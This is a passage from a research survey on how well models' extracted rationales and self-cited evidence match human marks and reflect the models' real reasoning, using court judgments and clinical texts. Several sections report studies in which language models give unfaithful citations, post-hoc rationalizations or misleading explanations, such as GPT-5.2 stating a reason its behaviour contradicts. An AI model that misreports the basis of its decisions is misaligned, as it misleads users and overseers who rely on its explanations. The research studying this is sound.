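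Reading each sentence alone keeps out information from the surrounding text, but it also removes context that a reader needs. A sentence saying that "he" suffered two broken ribs doesn't identify him or explain how he was injured. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend showing users the selected sentence in its original context. The problem would be smaller for court cases, because their paragraphs are more self-contained.

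### Training on human rationales

Human rationales often improve selections, but they may not justify the cost of collecting them. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, compared collecting rationales with labelling more documents. They used US pathology reports that specialists had labelled with one of 69 primary cancer sites (the part of the body where the cancer began). The highlighted rationales averaged about 14 words, or about 4% of a report.

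The researchers trained two models, one standard and one with an extra attention mechanism for phrases. They added either rationales or additional complete reports to the training data, treating each rationale as a short document with its own label. Macro-F1 averages F1 across the cancer sites, counting rare and common sites equally.

| Training data | Standard: accuracy | Standard: macro-F1 | Phrase attention: accuracy | Phrase attention: macro-F1 |
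|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87,252 reports | 88.5% | 56.7% | 90.0% | 59.7% |
| The same + 96,679 rationales | 88.8% | 57.1% | 90.4% | 61.7% |
| The same + 96,679 other reports | 90.3% | 61.1% | 90.8% | 62.5% |

Additional reports helped more than rationales in every comparison, although the difference was small for the phrase model. Metzner and colleagues recommend using annotation time to label new reports if accuracy is the goal.

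The comparison probably favours the additional reports somewhat. Specialists wrote rationales when they disagreed with an automatic system's diagnosis, so the original training reports were ones the system had got wrong. The additional reports came from the general collection, as did most of the test reports, so they may have helped partly because they were more typical.

Small numbers of rationales were even less useful. When Metzner and colleagues added 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for each of ten common sites, overall performance generally fell. Keeping only rationales with good sufficiency scores didn't reliably help.

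They also trained models on rationales alone, or on reports with the rationales removed. The standard model was 80.1% accurate with rationales alone and 88.1% accurate with the remaining text, almost the same as with full reports. As in the court cases, text that people or models leave out of a rationale can still contain most of the information needed for the label.

Rationales had a clearer benefit for which words the phrase model gave the most attention. Adding rationales to the reports produced the greatest overlap with the specialists' highlights. Adding more reports did about as well for attention to individual words, but not for phrases. High attention doesn't prove that a word influenced the prediction, so this is evidence that the model's highlights became more plausible, not more faithful.

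Kamp and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on the model. When directing attention to human rationales improved a model's average score, the gain was consistent across repeated runs in 83% of cases for BERT, but in 43%, 25% and 0% for the other three models. These figures are rough because each setting had only three runs.

How researchers combine several people's marks may matter too. For hate speech, Kamp and colleagues' models mostly benefited more from words that any annotator had marked than from words that all of them had marked. If the same were true of court cases, training on all five paragraphs that either lawyer marked in the torture case would be better than training on the three they agreed on. But social media posts are much shorter than judgments, and marking too many paragraphs could teach an extractor to select almost everything.

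## Asking a language model to cite its paragraphs

A general-purpose language model can do this task without any training on rationales. The user puts the numbered facts into a prompt and asks which articles the applicant invoked and which paragraphs support the answer. For the invented torture case, the model might reply "Article 3, based on paragraphs 3, 7, 8 and 9", the same paragraphs the trained model selected.

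Chalkidis and colleagues' court model masks the paragraphs it rejects, although some information leaks past the mask. A prompted model instead reads all ten paragraphs and writes its reply one token at a time, with the paragraph numbers as part of that text. Its citations are therefore not guaranteed to be faithful. It can base the label on the handcuffing in paragraph 4 without citing that paragraph, or cite paragraph 9 without having used it. If it writes the label first, it may choose paragraphs to fit the label. If it writes the paragraph numbers first, they may influence the label, but so can everything else in the prompt.

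The model doesn't give each paragraph a score, so researchers usually calculate F1. To calculate mRP or average precision, they would have to ask the model for a ranking, which would also be generated text.

Prompting the model twice would restore some of the restriction. The first prompt would ask for the relevant paragraphs, and the second would contain only those paragraphs and ask for the label. *EviGen* (2026) describes a similar clinical system, which selects the evidence first and passes only that evidence to the language model that writes the rationale. Even with two prompts, the model might recognize a well-known court judgment and answer from memory.

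Other researchers give the model the label and ask only for the supporting text. Popovič and Färber (2025), in *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass*, had Qwen2.5-32B mark the passages that show whether one text supports or contradicts a statement. The marked passages had an intersection over union of 69% with manually marked ones. Popovič and Färber used manually marked data to choose the model and prompt from 15 models and 20 prompts, so the figure may be slightly optimistic. They call anything above 50% good agreement and credit that threshold to DeYoung and colleagues, who used it only to decide whether two spans match. The method can produce training data cheaply, but it can't explain the model's predictions, because the model didn't choose the labels.

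### Checking that the cited text exists

The simplest check is whether each cited paragraph number exists in the document, which a program can test by comparing the cited numbers with the document's own. In the ten-paragraph torture case, this would catch a reference to paragraph 12. It would accept a reference to paragraph 10, which is about the man's release from prison and has nothing to do with torture.

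Quotations are more informative because they show which detail the model is pointing to, but models often copy them wrongly. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, asked two language models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, to predict the outcomes of clinical trials from their protocols and to support each prediction with up to five verbatim quotations. A program then checked each quotation in two steps:

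1. It searched the protocol for the exact words.
2. If it didn't find them, it looked for a passage with a similarity of at least 0.85 and counted the quotation as located there.

Between 77% and 80% of the quotations were verbatim. Between 16% and 19% couldn't be located even by the second step, although the text of each protocol was at most 3,000 characters long.

The second step is useful for small slips such as a missing comma, but it can also let through errors that change the meaning. Paragraph 7 of the torture case says that the doctor "recorded two broken ribs and bruising across his back", and a quotation with "three" instead of "two" would be similar enough to pass. A careful check would therefore show the reader the original passage instead of the model's version.

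Copying gets harder as documents get longer. *EviGen* reports that models given the full context failed more often at quoting exactly than at drawing conclusions consistent with what they quoted. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, was nearly perfect at drawing consistent conclusions but poor at quoting exactly. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that models reliably cited the right document but had much more trouble finding the exact passage within it.

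Paragraph numbers avoid the copying problem, since the model has only to write "7", but they don't show which detail it was pointing to.

### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression

In a study published in August 2026, Raina and colleagues used this kind of prompt on 30 European Court of Human Rights judgments about Article 10, the right to freedom of expression. All were published from April 2025 onwards. They chose recent cases because models in their early experiments had memorized older ones, especially famous ones. GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so it could still include about half of the cases.

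For each case, GPT-5.4 received the facts and the relevant national law, about 5,000 words on average. It had to write an assessment of up to 1,000 words, refer to the facts in the Court's style ("see paragraph 12"), and predict whether the Court had found a violation. It also received a list of the earlier judgments the Court had cited, which a lawyer forecasting a real case would not have, and had to work out where to cite each one.

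The researchers compared three prompts:

- The minimal prompt described the task and the format, but not how to reason about Article 10.
- The expert prompt set out four steps: whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it was lawful, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.
- The guide prompt gave the model the Court's official guide to Article 10. The model first derived its own list of steps from the guide and then applied them.

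Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated assessments of 22 of the cases. They saw two of the three versions side by side, together with the Court's own assessment. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present and rated how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5. They also rated how concise the whole assessment was. Three language models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated the assessments on the same criteria.

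| Prompt | F1 against the Court's references | Correct predictions | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (model judges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.51 | 82% | 3.95 | 3.61 |
| Expert | 0.51 | 77% | 4.45 | 4.13 |
| Guide | 0.53 | 77% | 4.22 | 4.00 |
| Always "violation" | – | 77% | – | – |

The expert prompt produced the most comprehensive assessments but made no difference to which paragraphs the model cited or how well it predicted violations. The last step of the version printed in the appendix reverses the rule, instructing the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary in a democratic society and no violation if it wasn't. If the researchers used this version, GPT-5.4 must not have followed that step as written, because its predictions under any two prompts differed in at most one case.

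#### Too many paragraphs

GPT-5.4 never cited a paragraph number that didn't exist, but it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with the Court's 13 or so. Raina and colleagues interpret the extra citations as hedging.

With these averages, an F1 of 0.51 means that the two lists shared about nine paragraphs. Precision was therefore only about 0.4, so more than half of the model's citations were to paragraphs that the Court did not refer to. Recall was about two thirds, partly because some of the Court's references were to paragraphs that were not in the model's input, such as those on the parties' arguments. When the researchers counted only the paragraphs in the input, recall was 81% to 86%.

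How impressive GPT-5.4's F1 is depends on how many paragraphs it had to choose from. Citing every paragraph would score about 0.5, as good as GPT-5.4, if an input had 30 numbered paragraphs, but only about 0.3 if it had 60. A baseline that cites everything would have been easy to add and would have shown how much better GPT-5.4 did, if at all.

Some of the extra citations may also be good ones. The Court's references are a silver rationale, so they miss some of the facts that the judges used. Judgments also repeat themselves, and a model may lose points for over-citation partly because it cites a different account of an event from the one the Court cites. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how such repetition affects the scores of 91 systems that answer questions about long documents and quote their evidence. When the scoring accepted any passage that stated the same fact, GPT-4o's F1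 rose from 0.65 to 0.72, and one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th place to 19th.

It is tempting to compare 0.51 with the silver F1 of 0.41 that the best model reached in 2021, but the tasks differ too much:

- The 2021 scores come from 50 cases about life, torture, liberty and fair trials, where the facts matter more than they do under Article 10.
- GPT-5.4 knew which article was at issue, while the 2021 model had to work out the articles from the facts.
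- GPT-5.4 was forecasting a ruling, and the 2021 model was predicting what the applicant had complained about.
- Raina and colleagues kept only the Court's references from its discussion of the merits under Article 10, and some of those lay outside the input. The 2021 silver rationales contain only paragraphs from the facts.
- A sparsity penalty held the 2021 model to about 30% of the paragraphs, while GPT-5.4 could cite as many as it liked.

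A fair comparison would require running both models on the same cases with the same instructions.

#### Good reasoning and correct predictions

The accuracy figures are a poor measure of GPT-5.4's legal ability. The Court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" would give 77% accuracy. GPT-5.4 matched that with the expert and guide prompts, and got one more case right with the minimal prompt.

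Better-rated assessments weren't more likely to end in the right prediction. Across 60 rated assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and correctness was 0.08, and the average rating was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for judging the reasoning. The evidence is thin, because most of the ratings were high, few of the predictions were wrong, and 60 ratings are too few to rule out a correlation of about 0.3. But their conclusion is still sensible, because a program can score 77% on this dataset without reading anything.

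An assessment can refer to real facts and still go wrong, as in *Tergek v. Türkiye*, where a prison withheld letters containing pages printed from the internet. A judge at first ruled that withholding one of the letters had been unlawful, and GPT-5.4 gave this ruling a lot of weight. It wrote that the facts strongly supported a finding that the interference was unlawful, but then moved on to the next step instead of predicting a violation on that ground. The Court accepted that the prison had a legal basis, partly because nobody had disputed it, but that information was in the parties' submissions, which the model didn't have.

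The model's discussion of whether the measure was necessary also scored only 2 out of 5. It missed the practical point that decided the case: staff can't be expected to search large bundles of printouts for hidden messages. Checking paragraph numbers would not reveal any of these problems.

#### Can models replace the students?

The model judges agreed with each other about comprehensiveness much more than the students did (an alpha of 0.41, compared with 0.09). But each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with one another but aren't a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, the judges barely agreed with each other (0.08, compared with 0.11 for the students).

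The students' alpha is low because nearly all their ratings were 4 or 5, which makes agreement by chance likely. Their comprehensiveness ratings were still within one point of each other 87% of the time, and all three students ranked the prompts in the same order.

However, noisy human ratings also limit how well any judge can score. If alpha is a fair measure of reliability, the average of three such ratings has a reliability of only about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then have an expected correlation of about 0.48 with that average, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable by that standard. The study therefore gives good reason not to trust model judges on these ratings yet, but it can't show whether the judges or the students are closer to the truth. Namazov and colleagues, who also tried language models as judges, had experts evaluate extracted rationales instead of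 written assessments.

### Newer models

GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, and the stronger models released since then may score higher. Few results show how well those models select paragraphs, but two studies from October 2026 test something similar.

*From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) compares models on both labels and evidence, using a newer version of the Evidence Inference dataset of clinical trials and several other datasets. The best model for labels was often not the best for evidence. On the clinical trials, Gemini Pro 3.1 was among the strongest on labels, but Gemini Flash 3.7 matched the marked evidence best. On another dataset, GPT-5.5 led on labels and Claude Opus 4.8 led on evidence. Better examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.5's F1 overlap with the marked evidence by 3 to 8 points.

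*VELD-QA* (2026) tests whether models can find the evidence for an answer in a long document. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly with the whole document than with three pages chosen by a search program. This advantage shrank from 5–8 points to 1.6–3.5 points when documents were longer than 100 pages. Even the best results with whole documents were 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with only the pages that contained the evidence. These models therefore still lose some accuracy when they have to find the evidence themselves, but much less than a model that handles long documents poorly, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

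### Whether the model used what it cites

Raina and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.4's predictions depended on the paragraphs it cited. We can't tell from the model's internal reasoning either, because OpenAI returned at most a short summary of it. The reasoning billed averaged 1,700 to 3,550 tokens per case, which is longer than the visible assessment.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the source supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the model used the source to produce the claim. A model may produce a fact learned in training and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. The reply would look the same if the model had taken the fact from the document, so to tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look inside the model or change the input and check how the output changes.

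#### Deleting the cited passages

Shen applied ERASER's approach to the clinical trials. A model gave a probability that a trial would end early and quoted its evidence. Shen then deleted the quoted passages and asked again. For comparison, he deleted the same number of random passages of similar total length. The table gives the average change in the probability over 250 protocols. The last row is for a simple statistical model that adds up the weights of named concepts, so its explanation comes directly from its calculation.

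| Model | Change without the cited passages | Change without random passages | Ratio | Same prediction without the cited passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 0.152 | 0.110 | 1.4 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.109 | 0.091 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Statistical model | 0.133 | 0.051 | 2.6 | 0% |

Deleting the passages that the language models cited had only slightly more effect than deleting passages at random. The difference was larger when the models estimated how many people a trial would enrol. There, deleting the cited passages had about 1.8 times the effect of random deletion, about the same as for the statistical model.

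The poor results on early endings may have causes other than bad citations. Both language models were only slightly better than guessing on this task, with balanced accuracies of 61% and 63%, so there may have been little evidence for them to cite. Both also gave round numbers, and the probabilities from deepseek-v4-flash were all multiples of 5%. Rounding hides small changes and makes identical answers more likely. If a model's answers vary from run to run, that variation adds to both columns and pulls the ratio towards 1. Running each unedited protocol twice would show how large this effect is.

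#### Planting words in another passage

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tried to change which passage a model cited without changing its answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a question and five retrieved passages, and asked it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer to the end of a passage the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked again.

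In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still there.

This happened for 14% and 15% of the sentences on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the model didn't cite those passages for those sentences. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better, and one of them did slightly worse. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward a model for citing the passage it used.

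The planted words make the passage look like a source for the claim, so moving the citation there can make some sense. The test probably also misses other unfaithful citations, because it checks for only one cause, a match between the wording of the answer and the passage. It would be easy to try on court cases. If the model cites paragraph 7 for the man's injuries, a researcher could add "two broken ribs and" to the end of paragraph 10 and see whether the citation moves. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and larger ones may be less affected by planted words.

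#### Comparing the answer with the explanation

Researchers can also use an attribution method to rank the input words by their influence on the model's answer, and again by their influence on its explanation. If the explanation describes the reasons for the answer, the two rankings should be similar. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared these rankings for two small Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. The correlation was about the same for right and wrong answers.

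The model's explanations also varied a lot. For the larger model on one dataset, the best of five explanations of the same answer averaged a correlation of 0.32 and the worst 0.05. Training the models to prefer the better ones helped, even on other datasets, but an improvement measured with one attribution method didn't carry over to the other. So it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the explanations and how much from the methods that measure them.

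Comparing a model's explanation with an outside model is easier to run. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, used simple word-based classifiers to find the words that typically indicate each label. DeepSeek-R1's explanations contained more of the words that supported its label when the label was correct, and more of the words that contradicted it when the label was wrong. This pattern could help flag doubtful predictions, but Patil acknowledges that it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the important words come from the classifiers and not from DeepSeek-R1.

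#### Asking the model to change its own mind

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked models to label ERASER's film reviews and e-SNLI sentence pairs, then edit each text as little as possible to change their own label. They counted an explanation as faithful if the model then labeled the edited text differently. They tested ten models with about one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits within the words that people had marked.

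When the researchers asked for the key evidence before the edit, the edits matched the human marks better but succeeded less often. Refining a prompt by its agreement score is therefore risky. For example, asking GPT-5.4 to identify the legally relevant paragraphs before it answers might produce a more convincing list that is less related to its prediction.

#### A more favourable result

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked each model to make a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain it. Other models then predicted that model's decision for a similar description, with and without the explanation.

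Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

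Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the four men.

This result is compatible with the less favourable ones, because an explanation can convey a model's general tendencies and still cite the wrong sentence as the reason for a particular answer. The descriptions were also only a few lines long, with perhaps ten features each, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can report which of 40 paragraphs it relied on.

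#### Are the tests suitable at all?

In a position paper from July 2026, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit explanations that a language model writes about itself. They give three main reasons:

- The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so a single run proves little.
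- Models can react to trivial changes, such as a missing comma. If removing paragraph 3 changes the prediction, the cause may be the editing and not the loss of the beating.
- Models can answer from what they learned in training. They may still judge a review as positive after every word of praise is gone, or refuse to answer because the text looks odd.

Researchers can address the first two objections by repeating each run and comparing the effect with that of a harmless edit, much as Shen later did with random passages. The third is less of a problem than it appears. If a model cites certain words as the basis for its answer but gives the same answer without them, the explanation is doubtful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out. The exception is when the document contains other evidence for the same label.

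Mayne and colleagues had avoided one of these difficulties a few months earlier. They compared real descriptions from existing datasets instead of cutting words out of a text, so the model never saw damaged input. Their test still assumes that a model treats similar inputs similarly, which the second objection disputes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps someone make a better decision. They want people to treat a model's explanation as an argument to examine and to make the decision themselves. Under this approach, a lawyer could use GPT-5.4's 21 citations as a reading list, since they include most of the facts in the input that the Court later cited. But Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Unfaithfulness matters less for a reading list, which the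 lawyer can check against the facts, than for an audit of why the model predicted a violation.

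## What a high or low score shows about a model's reasoning

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, selecting the same paragraphs as a lawyer doesn't show that a model reasoned like one. They hold that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use human marks at all, because an explanation method has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. If a model wrongly predicts a complaint about property, a faithful rationale contains whatever text led to the error, and no lawyer would have marked that text as support for such a complaint.

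They are just as wary of experiments that measure whether explanations help people make decisions. A program could highlight random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the program worked.

### Evidence and explanation

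In *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction*, Pruthi, Dhingra and colleagues (2020) distinguish between highlighted passages that serve as evidence and those that serve as explanations. Evidence is text that lets a user quickly check whether a label is right. It depends on the task, not the model, so researchers can compare it with human marks. An explanation describes why a particular model made its prediction, and researchers have no known correct answer to compare it with. In the paper's example, a classifier may call a review of "a horror movie that lacks cohesion" negative because of the word "horror", since horror films tend to get poor ratings. That word belongs in the explanation, but no expert would mark it as evidence that the reviewer disliked the film.

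A model's selected evidence can match human marks much more closely without its predictions becoming more accurate. Researchers trained BERT on 25,000 film reviews, plus 1,200 with marked evidence. Selecting the words with the highest attention gave an F1 of 27.7 against the human marks. Adding a component that learned from the marks raised the F1 to 46.3, while label accuracy stayed at about 93%. Researchers can also choose which label this component should support, so it can find evidence for the label that the classifier rejected. The selected text may be useful, but it can't all be the reason for the prediction.

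Chalkidis and colleagues call their approach user-centric, meaning they want models to justify decisions much as people do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and argues that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" when someone uses a model's advice to make a decision, and that the explanation should instead let that person check the answer. For example, solving a maze is slow, but if a program highlights a path, anyone can check whether it reaches the exit, regardless of how the program found it.

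This argument supports rationale extraction less than it seems to. Fok and Weld list 29 experimental results on people who made decisions with AI advice. Explanations clearly helped people and AI together do better than either alone in only five of these, and in all five, people could use the explanation to check the answer. Five other results involved text highlighted by its importance to the model, on tasks such as spotting fake reviews, and Fok and Weld judge that none of these highlights let people check the answer. Extracted passages did help with factual questions, where a sentence from a trusted source can confirm the answer.

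Allegations are closer to factual questions than rulings are. A lawyer who reads paragraph 3 of the invented torture case, where the applicant says officers punched and kicked him, can see that a complaint about ill-treatment is likely. A predicted violation is much harder to check, because the facts alone rarely decide the ruling. The lawyer also can't confirm from the selected paragraphs that the applicant made no other complaint, since the facts behind another complaint might be in paragraphs the model left out.

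In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg object to making plausibility a goal for the model, because people consult an explanation to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it is correct. If the decision is wrong, a persuasive justification makes the error harder to notice. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a convincing rationale is evidence that a language model can write rationales, but not that it can explain its decisions. People also give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly switched its outcome.

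Much of this dispute is about what the extracted paragraphs are for, because a lawyer who wants to know which paragraphs to read needs something different from one who is auditing the model.

### Three invented models

Three hypothetical models show which scores can reveal bad reasoning. Each correctly predicts the torture complaint in the ten-paragraph case, giving it a probability of 0.90 from the full text and 0.30 from an empty document. As before, the lawyer marked paragraphs 3, 4 and 7.

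The country model predicts torture whenever the respondent state (the state that the applicant is suing) often faces torture complaints. Suppose that only paragraph 1 names the country, and that a separate extractor, trained to copy lawyers' marks, selects paragraphs 3, 4 and 7. These are exactly the paragraphs the lawyers marked, and the predicted label is right, so both the agreement score and a joint score that also requires the right label are perfect. The removal tests show that the prediction doesn't depend on the selected paragraphs. The probability drops to 0.30 when the model reads only those paragraphs, and stays at 0.90 when it reads only the others.

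If every paragraph mentioned the country, the selected paragraphs would be enough for the prediction and the sufficiency score would look perfect. Only the comprehensiveness score would show that the model could make the same prediction without them.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a subtler version, in which the extractor makes the decision itself. In their example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The extractor has learned to treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review. It has also learned to imitate human rationales, which wouldn't cite the country, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The predictor sees only that word and predicts a negative review. Testing the predictor won't reveal the problem, because it does rely on "disappointed", but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the full review reveals it by making the prediction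 positive.

The prison model relies on mentions of prison, which were common in the torture cases it learned from. It selects paragraphs 9 and 10, about the prison clinic and the man's release. The lawyer marked neither, so F1 is 0. Both faithfulness scores are rightly as good as they can be, because the rationale accurately identifies what the model relied on, even though it is a bad reason to predict torture. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness wouldn't learn that the model also predicts torture for prisoners who complain only about their trial.

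The examination model reacts only to the words "medical examination". Suppose paragraph 7 reports that a medical examination found two broken ribs and bruising. The model selects only that paragraph. Its precision and faithfulness scores are perfect, but the model would be just as confident if the examination had found nothing.

| Model | Selected paragraphs | F1 | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
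|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 3, 4, 7 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Prison | 9, 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Examination | 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Injury | 7 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

The injury model in the last row reacts to the broken ribs, as a lawyer would, but every paragraph-level score for this case is the same for it as for the examination model. Agreement scores depend only on which paragraphs a model selects or how it ranks them, and removal tests depend only on the model's output when whole paragraphs are present or absent. The words "medical examination" and "two broken ribs" are in the same paragraph, so every test keeps or removes them together, and the two models give the same output.

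A researcher can tell a model that relies on injuries from one that relies on medical examinations by editing the paragraph. If the edited version says the examination found no injuries, only the injury model becomes less confident. Other cases can also reveal the difference. When a prisoner has a routine medical examination on arrival, the examination model selects that paragraph and a lawyer doesn't, so precision falls. But if nearly every examination in the test cases finds an injury, the average score will barely change. Chalkidis and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their own models by reading the selected paragraphs.

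### Combining the two kinds of score

The invented models suggest how to read agreement and faithfulness together:

| Agreement | Faithfulness | What the scores support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relied on paragraphs that people also find relevant | Which details in them it reacted to |
| High | Low | The rationale points to relevant text but probably doesn't explain the prediction | Whether repeated evidence hid the influence of the selected paragraphs |
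| Low | High | The model relied on text that the annotator didn't mark | Whether that text is a bad reason or one that the annotator left out |
| Low | Low | Very little about the model's reasons | Whether its real reasons are good or bad |

Raina and colleagues measured only agreement for GPT-5.4's citations, so we don't know which row they belong in.

Low agreement is especially ambiguous when a case contains the same kind of evidence many times. Suppose a case has 25 paragraphs and a lawyer marks ten of them, each about a separate extension of the applicant's detention. One model selects only four of the ten. Another selects 18 paragraphs, including eight of the ten. Both have an F1 of 0.57, but the first model's selection gives good reasons for predicting a complaint about liberty, while most of the second's is irrelevant. Precision reflects this difference, at 1.00 and 0.44, but is a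 reliable measure of it only if the lawyer marked every relevant paragraph.

Because six similar paragraphs remain after the removal test, the cautious model has low comprehensiveness as well as low agreement. Its sufficiency is still good, so it would be a mistake to combine the two faithfulness scores into one.

Chalkidis and colleagues interpret their models' low mRP as a sign that the models partly rely on paragraphs that don't justify the allegations. The low mRP shows that the models rank many unmarked paragraphs highly, but it doesn't show that the predictor used them. That inference is reasonable in their design because the predictor receives only the selected paragraphs, apart from the leaks. The inference would be much weaker for a separate extractor like the country model's.

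### Shortcuts in court classifiers

The country model is fairly plausible. T.Y.S.S and colleagues looked for legally irrelevant information that helps classifiers predict this court's cases. They found the clearest examples in a 2019 dataset, where the task was to predict whether the judges found any violation.

About 2,600 of the dataset's 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court rejected them on formal grounds without deciding whether the state had breached anyone's rights. The dataset labels them as having no violation. Almost all of them open with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation that is missing from the facts of other cases. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into a case with a violation, trained models changed their prediction.

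A classifier could also use paragraph numbers to tell which cases were admissible, because the facts in those cases follow a section on procedure and so start at a higher number. A classifier trained with the numbers had a macro-F1 of 81, which fell to 51 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases.

These findings are convincing because the predictions changed when the researchers changed the text. The evidence for the other two shortcuts, case length and the respondent state, is less direct. Both differed between cases with and without a violation. The classifier also gave extra weight to the first words of sentences, which the researchers believe was a way of counting sentences.

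To find other irrelevant words, the researchers trained small decision trees to predict the labels from single words. An expert on the Court then sorted the most predictive words into relevant and irrelevant ones. Next, the researchers used adversarial training, in which extra components predict the country, the length and the presence of irrelevant words from the classifier's internal representation of the case. Training penalizes the classifier when these predictions are correct, so it has to learn a representation that predicts the label but contains as little of this information as possible.

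The researchers then ranked the paragraphs of each case with Integrated Gradients and compared the rankings with an expert's marks. The table gives R-precision:

| Task | Random | Original classifier | Without paragraph numbers | With adversarial training as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, development cases | 38.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
| Any violation, test cases | 28.2 | 29.7 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
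| Articles alleged | 36.7 | 39.1 | 41.5 | 44.8 |
| Articles violated | 36.7 | 40.1 | 41.9 | 46.0 |
| Articles violated, given the allegations | 36.7 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 44.9 |

The original classifiers agreed with the expert only slightly more than random rankings did. Removing the numbers and adding adversarial training raised agreement by 3.6 to 5.9 points, while the main F1 score for predictions changed by at most 1.3 points. Each row covers only 25 or 50 cases, and the gain from adversarial training was not statistically significant in two of the five rows, but agreement rose in all five.

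Most likely, the classifiers had used shortcuts and partly switched to better evidence. They may also have switched to other shortcuts, as T.Y.S.S and colleagues suspect because agreement stayed below 50% on every task.

Some of the expert's choices are also debatable. She counted a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning on its own, and the list of irrelevant words for predicting allegations includes "detained". Complaints about the right to liberty are usually about detention, so a classifier that learns to ignore the listed words may lose relevant evidence as well as irrelevant cues.

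The three article-level tasks use the 50 gold cases from 2021, on which the best extraction model had an mRP of 53.6, well above the 44.8 for allegations here. The higher score doesn't show that the extraction model reasoned better, because the difference in method could account for the whole gap. The extraction model ranked paragraphs with a component trained to select them, while T.Y.S.S and colleagues applied an attribution method to an ordinary classifier.

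### Better predictions, unchanged agreement

In Xu and colleagues' experiments with RAVE, classifiers that read both the facts of a case and the text of the Convention article at issue made better predictions than classifiers that read only the facts, but agreement stayed the same. All the classifiers were given a list of the articles the applicant had invoked and predicted which ones the judges would find violated.

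Adding the article raised micro-F1 by roughly 9 points with each of three versions of BERT, for example from 65.5 to 74.4. With or without the article, kappa between the classifiers' most important words and the lawyers' marks was between 0.11 and 0.12 for the first lawyer and between 0.09 and 0.10 for the second. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models might be "right for the wrong reasons".

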